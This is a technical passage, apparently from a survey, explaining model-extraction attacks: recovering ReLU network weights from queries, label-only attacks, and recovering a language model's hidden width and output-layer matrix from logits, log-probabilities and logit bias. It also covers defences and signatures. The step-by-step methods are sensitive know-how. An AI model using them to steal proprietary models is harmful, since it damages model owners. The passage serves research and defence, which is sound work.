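Sarangi and colleagues exclude feed-forward layers, and Bhattamishra and colleagues leave them to another algorithm. These layers are small ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron is *on* when its weighted sum is positive and *off*, returning zero, when the sum is negative. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The methods for recovering such networks all use the fact that the slope of the output changes only where a neuron switches, by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

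### One neuron, then two

Suppose a network with two inputs computes

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

A learner who keeps x₂ at 0 and raises x₁ gets an output of 0 up to x₁ = 2, and then a line with slope 3. The neuron therefore switches at (2, 0). Across that point, the output's slope changes from 0 to 3 in x₁ and from 0 to 6 in x₂.

The changes in slope, 3 and 6, are the two incoming weights multiplied by the outgoing weight, so the second incoming weight is twice the first. The learner can't find the weights' actual size because of the rescaling symmetry, so it can set the first to 1, which makes the incoming weights (1, 2) and the outgoing weight 3. The neuron's sum is zero at the switching point, so 1·2 + 2·0 + b = 0 and the bias b is −2.

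Now add a second neuron:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 5·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 5)

| Position on the line x₂ = 0 | Neurons that are on | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 2 | Second | −5 | 5 |
| x₁ between 2 and 5 | Both | −2 | 11 |
| x₁ above 5 | First | 3 | 6 |

At x₁ = 2 the slopes change by 3 and 6, as before, because the second neuron contributes equally on both sides and cancels in the difference. At x₁ = 5 the slopes change by 5 and −5. If the learner again sets the first weight to 1, the second neuron appears to have incoming weights (1, −1), bias −5 and outgoing weight 5.

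But the true incoming weights are (−1, 1), with bias 5. The learner's version is on exactly where the real neuron is off. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, swapping one for the other only adds a linear term to the output. That term changes the slope by the same amount on both sides of the switching point, so the learner can't determine the sign from the difference between the two slopes.

Jagielski and colleagues find the sign by changing one neuron's sum while holding the others at zero. In the example, both sums are zero at (4, −1), where the network returns 0. Moving from there to (6, −2) keeps the first neuron's sum at zero and should raise the second's to 3 if the learner has the sign right. The network still returns 0. It returns 15 at (2, 0), the same distance in the opposite direction, so the learner has to reverse the second neuron's sign. In a similar test of the first neuron, the network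 returns 9 at (5, 0) and 0 at (3, −2), which confirms that neuron's sign. The learner must be able to change each neuron's sum separately, so this method assumes fewer hidden neurons than inputs.

The learner can find a switching point without scanning the line, by computing where the linear pieces on either side meet. The output follows 25 − 5x₁ near x₁ = 0 and 19 − 2x₁ near x₁ = 4. These lines meet at x₁ = 2, at a height of 15, and a query there returns 15, which confirms the switching point. If the learner starts from x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 6 instead, the lines meet at x₁ = 3.875, at a height of 5.625, but the network returns 11.25 there. The mismatch shows that more than one neuron switches in between, so the learner splits the interval and tries again. Bisection alone would take an extra query for each binary digit of the position.

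### About dm queries for one hidden layer

Suppose the network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons. Recovering each of a neuron's d incoming weights takes a fixed number of queries near that neuron's switching point, so Jagielski and colleagues need on the order of dm queries in total. Finding the switching points takes about m log m queries, and finding the signs takes three queries per neuron. The output layer needs no new queries because the learner can solve for it from the answers already collected.

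In tests on handwritten-digit classifiers with 784 inputs, recovering a network with 16 hidden neurons took about 150,000 queries and recovering one with 128 took about 1.2 million, or about 12 queries per parameter in both cases. The copy of the smaller network gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images, and the copy of the larger one did so on all but two. The remaining errors arose because about one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong. A wrong weight leads to a wrong bias, which affects the neuron on every input.

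Jagielski and colleagues argue that the budget is optimal up to a constant factor because the model has dm unknown weights. This argument repeats the counting rule rather than proving the claim separately, and it assumes that each answer contains one number.

### Deeper networks, layer by layer

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extends the method to several hidden layers. The paper compares the problem to breaking a cipher by choosing messages and studying their encryptions. Neural networks are not designed to withstand such attacks, unlike modern ciphers, which took cryptographers decades to develop.

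In a network with several layers, a switching point found on a random line may come from a neuron in any layer. To identify the first-layer neurons, the learner measures the slope changes at many switching points. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat surface, so all its switching points give the same ratios of weights. A deeper neuron's surface bends wherever an earlier neuron switches, so its points generally give inconsistent ratios. Ratios that recur therefore belong to the first layer. Once the learner has recovered that layer, it can calculate the layer's outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to the next layer.

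However, the learner can't set those inputs freely. About half of the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given point, and the learner can't measure the weight attached to a neuron that is off there. It therefore gets an incomplete list of weights from each switching point and merges lists that agree where they overlap.

Errors also grow from layer to layer. In 64-bit arithmetic, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues correct each layer before moving on. They use the approximate weights to predict points where a neuron should switch, search nearby for the actual points, and solve for the weights again from those.

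| Layer sizes, input to output | Weights | Queries | Bound on the largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The networks with one hidden layer took 24 to 30 queries per weight, and the deeper ones took between about 90 and 310. Carlini and colleagues say their attack needs 100 times fewer queries than earlier work, but this applies only to the deeper networks. For the network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, an earlier method by Rolnick and Kording used about 4.2 million queries. With one hidden layer, the new attack needs at least twice as many queries as the 2019 method of Jagielski and colleagues, but it is more accurate. For the network with 128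 hidden neurons, the bound on the output error fell from about 34 to 4 × 10⁻⁸.

These results assume that the learner knows the architecture, can send any real numbers and sees the raw output in 64-bit precision.

### Signs when a layer is wider than its input

In every network in the table, each layer is no wider than the one before it. The learner can therefore often find an input that produces any chosen values in a hidden layer, which the sign test requires. In a layer wider than its input, the neurons' sums depend on one another, so the test fails.

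Carlini and colleagues handle this case by trying every combination of signs. They collect many switching points of one neuron in the next layer. With the correct signs, a single set of weights and a bias makes that neuron's sum zero at all of these points, which almost never happens with a wrong combination. The number of queries grows only linearly, but the computing time doubles with each extra neuron, so the query count alone can greatly understate the computation an attack needs. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

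According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026), Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle with a technique called neuron wiggling, which finds the signs in polynomial time. This means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Liu and colleagues have since recovered weights up to scale and sign in deeper networks than either earlier attack had reached.

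### What several logits add to one

A classifier usually returns one logit per class. Suppose the two-neuron network returns a second logit, for which the neurons' outgoing weights are −1 and 2 instead of 3 and 5. At (2, 0), where the first neuron switches, the slopes change as follows.

| Logit | Change of slope in x₁ | Change of slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 |
| Second | −1 | −2 |

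Both rows are multiples of the incoming weights (1, 2), and both columns are multiples of the outgoing weights (3, −1), so the table of changes has rank one. Abad and colleagues show that this holds whenever exactly one neuron switches, for any number of logits.

Using ten logits per answer instead of one makes this method more accurate, but doesn't cut the number of queries to a tenth, as the counting rule suggests it might, because the extra rows repeat the same ratios of incoming weights. Abad and colleagues estimate these ratios from the rank-one table that best fits all the measured changes. This takes no additional queries, since every answer already contains all the logits. In their tests with 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, it gave better estimates than a single logit, especially at 32 bits.

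The columns give a neuron's outgoing weights only in the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, they combine those weights with the weights of later layers. Abad and colleagues consider this information useful mainly for understanding what the outputs reveal, and say it doesn't directly strengthen a complete attack.

If the interface returns log-probabilities, the learner can use the differences between classes, as in softmax regression. These differences are also piecewise linear. If a neuron in the last hidden layer adds the same amount to every logit, its contribution cancels in the differences, so the learner can't detect its switching points.

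### When the architecture is unknown

In the attacks so far, the learner needs to know each layer's width to decide which of the weight lists it has found belong to the current layer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover the widths as well in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They start by guessing a width of one, run part of the attack, and raise the guess until the results fit.

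If the guess is too large, the learner includes neurons that don't belong to the layer. When it solves for the next layer, the weights on those neurons come out as zero. If the guess is two too large, each list of weights ends in two zeros.

The sign test also gives a clue about whether the guessed width is too small. With the correct width, only one of the two moves changes the output, but if the guess is too small, both do. Suppose a learner has found only the second neuron of the example and starts from its switching point (5, 0), where the network returns 9. Moving by (1, −1) gives 6 and moving by (−1, 1) gives 22, because both moves also affect the neuron the learner hasn't found.

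The learner also needs to know when it has reached the last hidden layer. A neuron in that layer always affects the output by the same multiple, its outgoing weight, while in earlier layers the multiple depends on which later neurons are on.

Shen and colleagues report fully recovering a range of networks, including some whose layers are wider than their input. They conclude that hiding the architecture is not a promising way to protect a model. This is consistent with Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's finding that slight uncertainty about an architecture can make certification very difficult, because their proof uses components that respond to a single rare pattern, and a search for switching points could easily miss such a neuron.

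### Neurons that never switch

Some neurons never switch on any input the interface accepts. Suppose the two-neuron network accepts only numbers between 0 and 1, as an image classifier might. The second neuron's sum, −x₁ + x₂ + 5, then lies between 4 and 6, so the neuron is always on and the network computes

3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − 5x₁ + 5x₂ + 25

The learner can measure the linear part but can't tell how the network produces it. Two always-on neurons whose contributions add up to −5x₁ + 5x₂ + 25 would give identical answers. With one hidden layer, the learner can add the linear part to its copy, which then matches the original on every accepted input. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, so leaving it out doesn't change the copy's output.

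In deeper networks, an always-on neuron causes more trouble because it feeds the next layer. A learner who hasn't recovered it has incomplete inputs for that layer and calculates the wrong weights. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, measured the effect by leaving one such neuron out of the ninth layer and trying to recover the tenth. Using more switching points reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks.

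### Labels only, and the cost of depth

If the interface returns only the winning label, the learner can't measure slopes, but it can trace the boundary where the label changes. This boundary is flat except where it crosses a neuron's switching surface and bends. The learner finds a boundary point by bisection, moves along the boundary until it bends, and measures the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend. Each bend gives partial information about a neuron's weights, and two or more bends from the same neuron can determine them up to scale and sign. According to Ito and colleagues, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first attack of this type, which works only for limited models and takes exponential computing time. In 2025, Carlini and a different group of co-authors presented an attack that they said runs in polynomial time.

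Ito and colleagues dispute that claim. The 2025 attack assumes that a polynomial number of queries is enough to find bends for every neuron. To test this, they trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on images of digits and clothing, then sent them random inputs. In each layer, they measured the lowest probability of any neuron being on and the lowest probability of any neuron being off. These probabilities fell roughly exponentially with depth. In a separate search that collected a million bends, the number found for each neuron was closely proportional to how often it switched. A learner with a million queries will therefore probably miss a neuron that switches off once in a billion inputs.

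Ito and colleagues measured the exponential trend on two image tasks but didn't prove that all deep networks follow it. They also used random inputs, and a learner who could choose inputs that cause rare switches might need fewer queries. But the same difficulty affects attacks that use logits, because they also need each neuron to switch.

Other researchers have found these neurons less troublesome. Ito and colleagues note that Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-on neurons in the model they examined, and that the 2025 label-only paper calls them rare. Liu and colleagues found neurons that almost never switched, but said the final layer could absorb their effect. In 2026, Abad and colleagues still described the 2025 attack as polynomial.

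Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy called *cross-layer extraction*. When a neuron doesn't switch, they work out its effect from bends produced by neurons in the next layer, which are easier to find. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neurons that seemed never to switch stay in the same state. Whether the work required for the attack grows exponentially with depth therefore depends partly on the goal. The attacker needs to find the rarest switches only if the copy must be right on every input, rather than with overwhelming probability.

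### Rounding and other defences

Jagielski et al. and Carlini et al. both say their attacks fail if the owner adds noise to the scores or returns only labels. Later label-only attacks show that hiding the scores doesn't protect every network, though it makes recovery harder.

Rounding, like noise, makes the learner's slope estimates less accurate, and the possible error grows as the queries get closer together. The learner calculates a slope by dividing the difference between two answers by the distance between their inputs. If answers are rounded to two decimals, each can be off by 0.005, so the slope can be off by 0.01 when the inputs are one unit apart and by 1 when they are 0.01 apart. Both inputs must lie within the same linear piece. A network with many neurons has short pieces, so rounding can hide its slopes, but it gives a small network little protection.

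Abad and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by spacing the queries as far apart as each piece allowed. Wider spacing can improve the estimates, but at low precision their test for whether two inputs share a piece became unreliable, and the spacing could make the results worse. Their experiments varied the precision of the network's own arithmetic, so they don't show how many decimals an owner can safely return.

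An owner could also change the network itself. Carlini and colleagues point out that their attack depends on the neurons having a piecewise linear activation function. With a smooth function such as tanh, the slope has no sudden changes to find. The results of Ito and colleagues suggest that an owner could also train a network so that some neurons almost never switch off. An attacker would struggle to recover those neurons' exact weights, but could still use cross-layer extraction to make a copy that is almost always right.

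## The output layer of a language model when every token's score is returned

The attacks on ReLU networks change the input by tiny amounts and observe the output. A language model's inputs are discrete tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore recover the last layer first, for which random prompts are sufficient.

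By the time a prompt reaches the last layer, the model has turned it into a single hidden vector g of h numbers. The last layer is a matrix W with V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and h columns. It produces the logits:

z = Wg

Each token's logit is the dot product of its row of W with g, so the layer is a softmax regression with input g. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues could solve for such a layer because a public encoder let them compute its input, but here both W and g are secret. The vocabulary size V is usually much larger than the hidden dimension h, which helps the learner. The first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

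Suppose one query returns all V logits. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that does this, but a learner can sometimes assemble the full list from several shorter answers.

### Four logits in a plane

For example, a model with V = 4 and h = 2 might turn three prompts into the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
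|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| sofa | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| roof | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| floor | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The learner sees only the last three columns. In every row, the third logit is twice the first minus the second, because the third hidden vector is 2·(1, 2) − (3, 1) and multiplying by W preserves linear combinations. Any further hidden vector would also be a combination of the first two, so all of this model's logit vectors lie in one plane in four-dimensional space.

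In general, all logit vectors lie in an h-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) calls this subspace the model's *image*. Because every logit vector lies in it, the logits of different tokens are related by fixed rules. In the example, the logit of "roof" is always the sum of those of "mat" and "sofa", and the logit of "floor" is always twice that of "mat" minus that of "sofa". Once the learner knows these rules, two logits are enough to predict the other two.

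Because of this, some tokens may never have the highest logit. If a token's row is the average of two other rows, its logit is the average of their logits and can't exceed both. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the image can find such tokens without knowing W.

### Reading the width from singular values

The number of independent answers is the rank of the table of logits, which equals the number of nonzero singular values. The table of the three answers above has singular values of 8.03, 6.29 and 0, so h = 2.

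Real models calculate with limited precision, so the last value would not be exactly zero. If the third answer had −0.99 where it should have −1, the singular value would be about 0.004. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for a sudden drop:

1. Send n different random prompts, with n somewhat larger than h, and store each answer as a column of a table.
2. Compute the table's singular values and sort them from largest to smallest.
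3. Find the pair of neighbours with the largest ratio. The number of values before the drop is the estimate of h.

The learner doesn't know h in advance but can tell whether n was large enough. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, each answer added a sizeable singular value until there were 2,048, and further answers added only tiny ones.

The number of prompts depends on h and not on the vocabulary size, because each answer contains all V logits. The learner can almost always find the width from the logits of any fixed set of more than h tokens. But if the vocabulary has h tokens or fewer, the answers can fill the entire space and there is no drop to find.

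### Recovering the matrix up to a change of basis

The same answers also give most of the information in W. In the example, the learner can use the first two answers as the columns of a matrix:

| Token | Row of W | Row of the learner's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| sofa | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| roof | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| floor | (2, −1) | (0, 5) |

This matrix equals WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The learner doesn't know G. The columns of the learner's matrix and of W span the same plane, but each matrix gives a point on that plane different coordinates. For example, the answer to prompt 3 is the learner's matrix times (2, −1), and also W times the true hidden vector (−1, 3).

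Carlini and colleagues build their matrix from the singular value decomposition of all the answers instead of picking h of them, which reduces the effect of numerical errors. The result is again W times an unknown invertible h × h matrix.

For the smallest LLaMA model, with about 7 billion parameters, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or 131 million. The unknown G accounts for h² = 16.8 million numbers, so the answers determine the other 114 million. This agrees with the counting rule, since the learner needs at least h answers, which contain hV numbers, and h² of those are used to describe the h unknown hidden vectors.

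Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models. Since they had the true weights, they could choose the G that best aligned the recovered matrix with W and then measure the remaining error.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Typical error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
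| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

A randomly initialised matrix was off by about 0.02, at least 30 times as much as any of the recovered ones.

A learner who recovers the last layer still doesn't have a working copy of the model, because they can't compute the hidden vector for a new prompt. That layer contains about 2% of the parameters in LLaMA 7B. The width also gives some indication of the model's total size, because wider models usually have more parameters.

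### Directions that the hidden vectors don't use

The estimate of GPT-2 Small's width was 11 too low. Carlini and colleagues found that the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 prompts spanned only 757 directions at the default precision. In 64-bit arithmetic the vectors spanned all 768, but they had such small components along about a dozen directions that rounding had hidden them. The method had correctly measured the rank of the answers, which was smaller than the width.

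A learner can recover W only in the directions that the hidden vectors span. If the second number of every hidden vector in the four-token example were zero, every logit vector would be a multiple of (1, 0, 1, 2), the first column of W, and the second column would have no effect on the logits. The singular values would suggest a model of width one, and the learner could not tell from the logits that a second column exists.

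In the extreme case, the hidden vector is the same for every prompt. If it is always (1, 2), every answer is (1, 2, 3, 0) and the rank is one. The learner knows only that the first column plus twice the second equals that answer. With LLaMA 7B's dimensions, a constant hidden vector would give the learner 32,000 numbers to determine a matrix with 131 million entries. More queries would not help, as with the attention head whose v is zero.

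The rank can also overstate the model's width. As a defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest adding extra columns to W after training and feeding them random noise. The columns must be small enough not to affect predictions noticeably but large enough to look like real directions. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 this way.

An owner could remove the low-dimensional subspace by inserting a nonlinear layer wider than the vocabulary before the logits, but that layer would be very large. Models that work with bytes instead of tokens avoid the problem more easily, since there are only 256 possible bytes. Some researchers have argued that removing the subspace would also improve a model's predictions, because a model confined to it can't produce every possible set of probabilities. Basri and Jacobs (2026) weaken that argument in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities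 of the Most Likely Tokens* by proving that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. Owners may therefore have little reason other than secrecy to change the design.

### What changes with log-probabilities

Most interfaces that return scores return log-probabilities. The hidden shift then moves each answer by a different amount in the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the raw log-probabilities can span h + 1 dimensions instead of h.

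The learner can remove the extra dimension by subtracting from each answer its average over the vocabulary. For prompt 1 in the example, the logits are 1, 2, 3 and 0, and the log-probabilities are −2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −3.44. Subtracting the average from either list gives −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5. Truong and colleagues used the same subtraction, but here the true logits need not average zero. The centred answers are what a model would return if each column of its W averaged zero, so the method recovers that centred matrix up to a change of basis. The learner loses only the part common to all rows, as in softmax regression.

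Finlayson and colleagues tested this on several Pythia models with widths between 512 and 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at the model's width each time. They then collected nearly 6,000 answers from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whose width was secret, and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They treated this as an upper limit, because corrupted answers add extra directions, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two. About 500 corrupted answers would explain the difference. Carlini and colleagues measured the width of two other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed their figures but asked them not to publish them, so readers can't use them to check the guess.

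Log-probabilities also contain traces of the number format in which the model calculated its logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed that 20 log-probabilities from one query are enough to identify that format. The blog post *precision extraction* explains that the format of the returned numbers does not indicate which one the model used, since interfaces usually return 32-bit numbers.

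To use the hidden shift, the learner searches for a number that, when added to every log-probability, gives values that a given format can represent. For example, BF16, a common 16-bit format, has so few digits that any logit between 16 and 32 must be a multiple of 1/8. Suppose three log-probabilities are −0.5637, −1.6887 and −3.4387. None is a multiple of 1/8, but adding 0.5637 to each gives 0, −1.125 and −2.875, all of which are. With 20 values, such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

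Zhang and colleagues could tell whether logits were in a 32-bit format, one of two 16-bit formats or an 8-bit format. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Rounding to BF16 can change a logit between 16 and 32 by up to 0.06, so a log-probability with many digits can be much less accurate for parameter recovery than it looks.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

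Nearly all current language models *normalise* the hidden vector just before the last layer. The most common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square, so the result always has the same length. The possible hidden vectors then lie on a sphere, which W maps to an ellipsoid within the h-dimensional subspace. Models usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale after normalising, but the learner can treat those scales as part of W.

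The ellipsoid's shape contains information that the subspace does not. Suppose the four-token model now normalises its hidden vectors to length 1. Let m be the logit of "mat" and r the logit of "roof". An ellipse centred at zero in the plane has the equation Am² + Bmr + Cr² = 1, and three answers determine the three unknown coefficients.

| Hidden vector (secret) | m | r | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
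| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | A + B + C = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | C = 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.36A + 0.84B + 1.96C = 1 |

The solution is A = 2, B = −2 and C = 1. Written as a symmetric matrix, these coefficients have rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and the inverse has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The entries of the inverse are the dot products of the two tokens' rows in W. The row for "mat" has squared length 1, the row for "roof" has squared length 2, and their dot product is 1, so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

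The learner then uses the rules that link the tokens to find the other two rows. It now knows the length of every row and all the angles between them, which determine W up to a rotation or reflection.

For a width of h, the symmetric matrix has h(h + 1)/2 unknown entries, and each prompt supplies one equation. For h = 4,096, that means 8,390,656 prompts, about 2,000 times as many as finding the subspace takes. If the model adds a bias after normalising, the bias moves the centre of the ellipsoid away from zero, which adds h unknowns and brings the total to 8,394,752.

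Each answer contains tens of thousands of logits, but once the learner knows the subspace, only h of those numbers are independent. The direction of the unknown hidden vector accounts for h − 1 of them, which leaves one equation about the shape.

Computing time is a worse obstacle than the number of prompts. Standard methods for solving 8.4 million equations with as many unknowns take time proportional to h⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Storing the coefficients for h = 4,096 in double precision would take about 560 terabytes. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) timed the fitting in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. They extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn that such a long extrapolation gives only a rough idea.

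The method works for small models. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it on a model with 14 million parameters, and Finlayson and colleagues on one with a million parameters and a width of 64. Real models add a small constant during normalisation to avoid dividing by zero, which puts the hidden vectors slightly inside the sphere. This complicated the work of Finlayson and colleagues, who found that general-purpose fitting sometimes returned a surface that was not an ellipsoid for small models. When they used an algorithm that allows only ellipsoids, their estimates were close to the true values, although the ellipsoid was slightly too small.

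No method can remove the remaining rotation using logits alone. Carlini and colleagues prove that an owner could rotate every hidden vector, adjust the other layers to match, and get a model with a different W and identical outputs. They suggest the rotation might still be found if the owner stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, as many do, because probably only one rotation would turn all the recovered weights into numbers that the format allows. Finding that rotation is very hard in general, but it might be easier for particular models.

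The normalisation step also affects the singular values. LayerNorm, an older version, subtracts the vector's average, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a bias that restores it. If the learner subtracts the average answer from all the answers, the bias cancels and the rank falls by one, whereas with RMSNorm the rank stays the same. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to distinguish the two in open models. They also found the drop in OpenAI's ada and babbage models, as they expected from the GPT-3 architecture.

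### The ellipsoid as a signature

Different models have different ellipsoids, so someone who knows a model's ellipsoid can check whether a list of log-probabilities came from that model. They reverse the last layer and test whether the resulting vector has length 1. The check requires only one list, and it doesn't require the prompt or the rest of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues had already proposed using the subspace for this purpose in 2024. An answer from one training checkpoint of a Pythia model fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. A customer could therefore use the subspace to check whether a provider has changed its model. If the answers change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or updated only other layers. If the subspace changes too, the last layer is different.

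But anyone who has collected about h answers can easily produce new lists of logits that lie in the subspace. In the four-token example, the logits 5, 5, 10 and 5 obey both rules, since 10 = 5 + 5 and 5 = 2·5 − 5. They are far from the ellipse, however, because 2m² − 2mr + r² is 50 instead of 1.

In a 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues generated answers with four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, and moved each answer into the other models' subspaces so that only the ellipsoids could distinguish the models. Each answer was closest to the ellipsoid of the model that generated it, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

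They suggest that providers could give their ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the log-probabilities. Someone could fool the check by splicing together genuine answers to different prompts, and the check is impossible if the interface returns no log-probabilities.

The protection against forgery also depends on how hard it is to fit the ellipsoid, but nobody has proved that a forger has to fit it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) notes that Finlayson and colleagues showed only that the ellipsoid's parameters are hard to recover. A forger might be able to produce new points on the ellipsoid without recovering them.

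### Noise affects the matrix more than the width

An owner who wants to hide the last layer can add noise to the logits. In the preprint *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) tested this on a toy model with h = 64 and logits of typical size 1. The table shows the ratio between the 64th and 65th singular values, which the learner uses to recognise the width, and the error in W after the best rotation.

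| Standard deviation of the noise | Ratio at the drop | Typical error in W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 2,490 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 248 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.04 |

The learner could still find the correct width when the noise was as large as the logits, though that much noise would make the answers of little use to customers. The error in the matrix grew in proportion to the noise. The width may be less clear in real models than in the toy model. GPT-2 Small uses about a dozen directions so weakly that ordinary rounding hides them, and modest noise would probably hide more.

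Storing the weights in fewer bits also adds a kind of noise, but apparently too little to matter. Carlini and colleagues compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of LLaMA 7B and recovered the same width from each with the same number of queries.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

A learner who knows W up to a rotation can turn any answer back into its hidden vector, up to the same rotation. This reveals the outputs of the layer below. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue from there and recover the network layer by layer, as can be done with ReLU networks, because the other layers are nonlinear. Khilar argues that a more basic obstacle is that the answers may not determine the weights of the layers below.

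In Khilar's second toy model, eight numbers describe each prompt. A fixed matrix turns them into a vector x of 64 numbers, and a layer of 32 tanh neurons computes a correction to x. The model adds the correction to x and normalises the sum to get the hidden vector. Each neuron has 64 incoming weights, for a total of 2,048.

Because x depends on only eight numbers, it varies in only eight of its 64 dimensions. A neuron's weights affect its output only through their components in those eight dimensions, so the other 56 components can take any value without changing the output. Across 32 neurons, this leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the 2,048 components undetermined. Khilar made large changes to these components, and the logits stayed the same to within about 10⁻¹⁴.

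This is the same problem as the unused columns of W, one layer further down. The figure of 1,792 follows from the choice of eight dimensions out of 64 and is not an estimate for real models. If x had varied in all 64 dimensions, none of the weights would have been hidden for this reason. To find out how much of a real transformer is hidden this way, someone would have to measure how many directions each layer's inputs vary in.

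The other 256 numbers aren't fully determined either, and Khilar did not recover them. The learner never sees x, so describing each prompt with eight different numbers and adjusting the weights to match would produce the same set of hidden vectors. Even the number of neurons is uncertain, because Khilar added two neurons with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, and they cancelled each other without changing any output.

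The width the learner measures can also be misleading in such a model. The toy model's hidden vectors spanned 40 dimensions, although its true width was 64 and eight numbers determined each vector. The tanh neurons bend the eight-dimensional set of inputs, and a bent surface can span more dimensions than a flat one, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that doesn't fit on a line. The singular values dropped cleanly at 40, and the ellipsoid fit didn't show that the measured width was wrong.

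A learner can detect the bending by comparing only hidden vectors that lie close together, because a small piece of a curved surface is almost flat. Khilar did this and estimated seven to eight dimensions. The learner would then know that a nonlinear layer lies below and roughly how many numbers pass through it, but not its weights. This would be harder in a language model, because the learner can't adjust a prompt gradually to get hidden vectors as close together as it likes.

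## Restricted interfaces: how the number of queries grows with the vocabulary

The method for recovering a language model's output layer needs the scores of many tokens for each prompt. Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually return them only for the K most likely tokens, and K might be 5 when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Until 2024, users of some commercial models could get the other scores with a *logit bias*, an option that adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI accepted values from −100 to 100 for up to 300 tokens per query.

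OpenAI illustrates an ordinary use of the option with the prompt "Once upon a". A user who doesn't want the model to continue with "time" can give that token a bias of −100, which in effect bans it.

### Reading a score against a reference token

A large positive bias lifts an unlikely token into the top K, so the interface returns its log-probability. The bias also changes the sum in the softmax, and therefore every token's probability, so the returned value differs from the token's original log-probability. The learner can cancel the change in the sum by subtracting the log-probability of an unbiased *reference token* in the same answer.

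The four-token model from the previous section had logits of 1, 2, 3 and 0 for the first prompt. If K = 3, the learner uses the most likely token, "roof", as the reference and adds 10 to the logits of "mat" and "floor".

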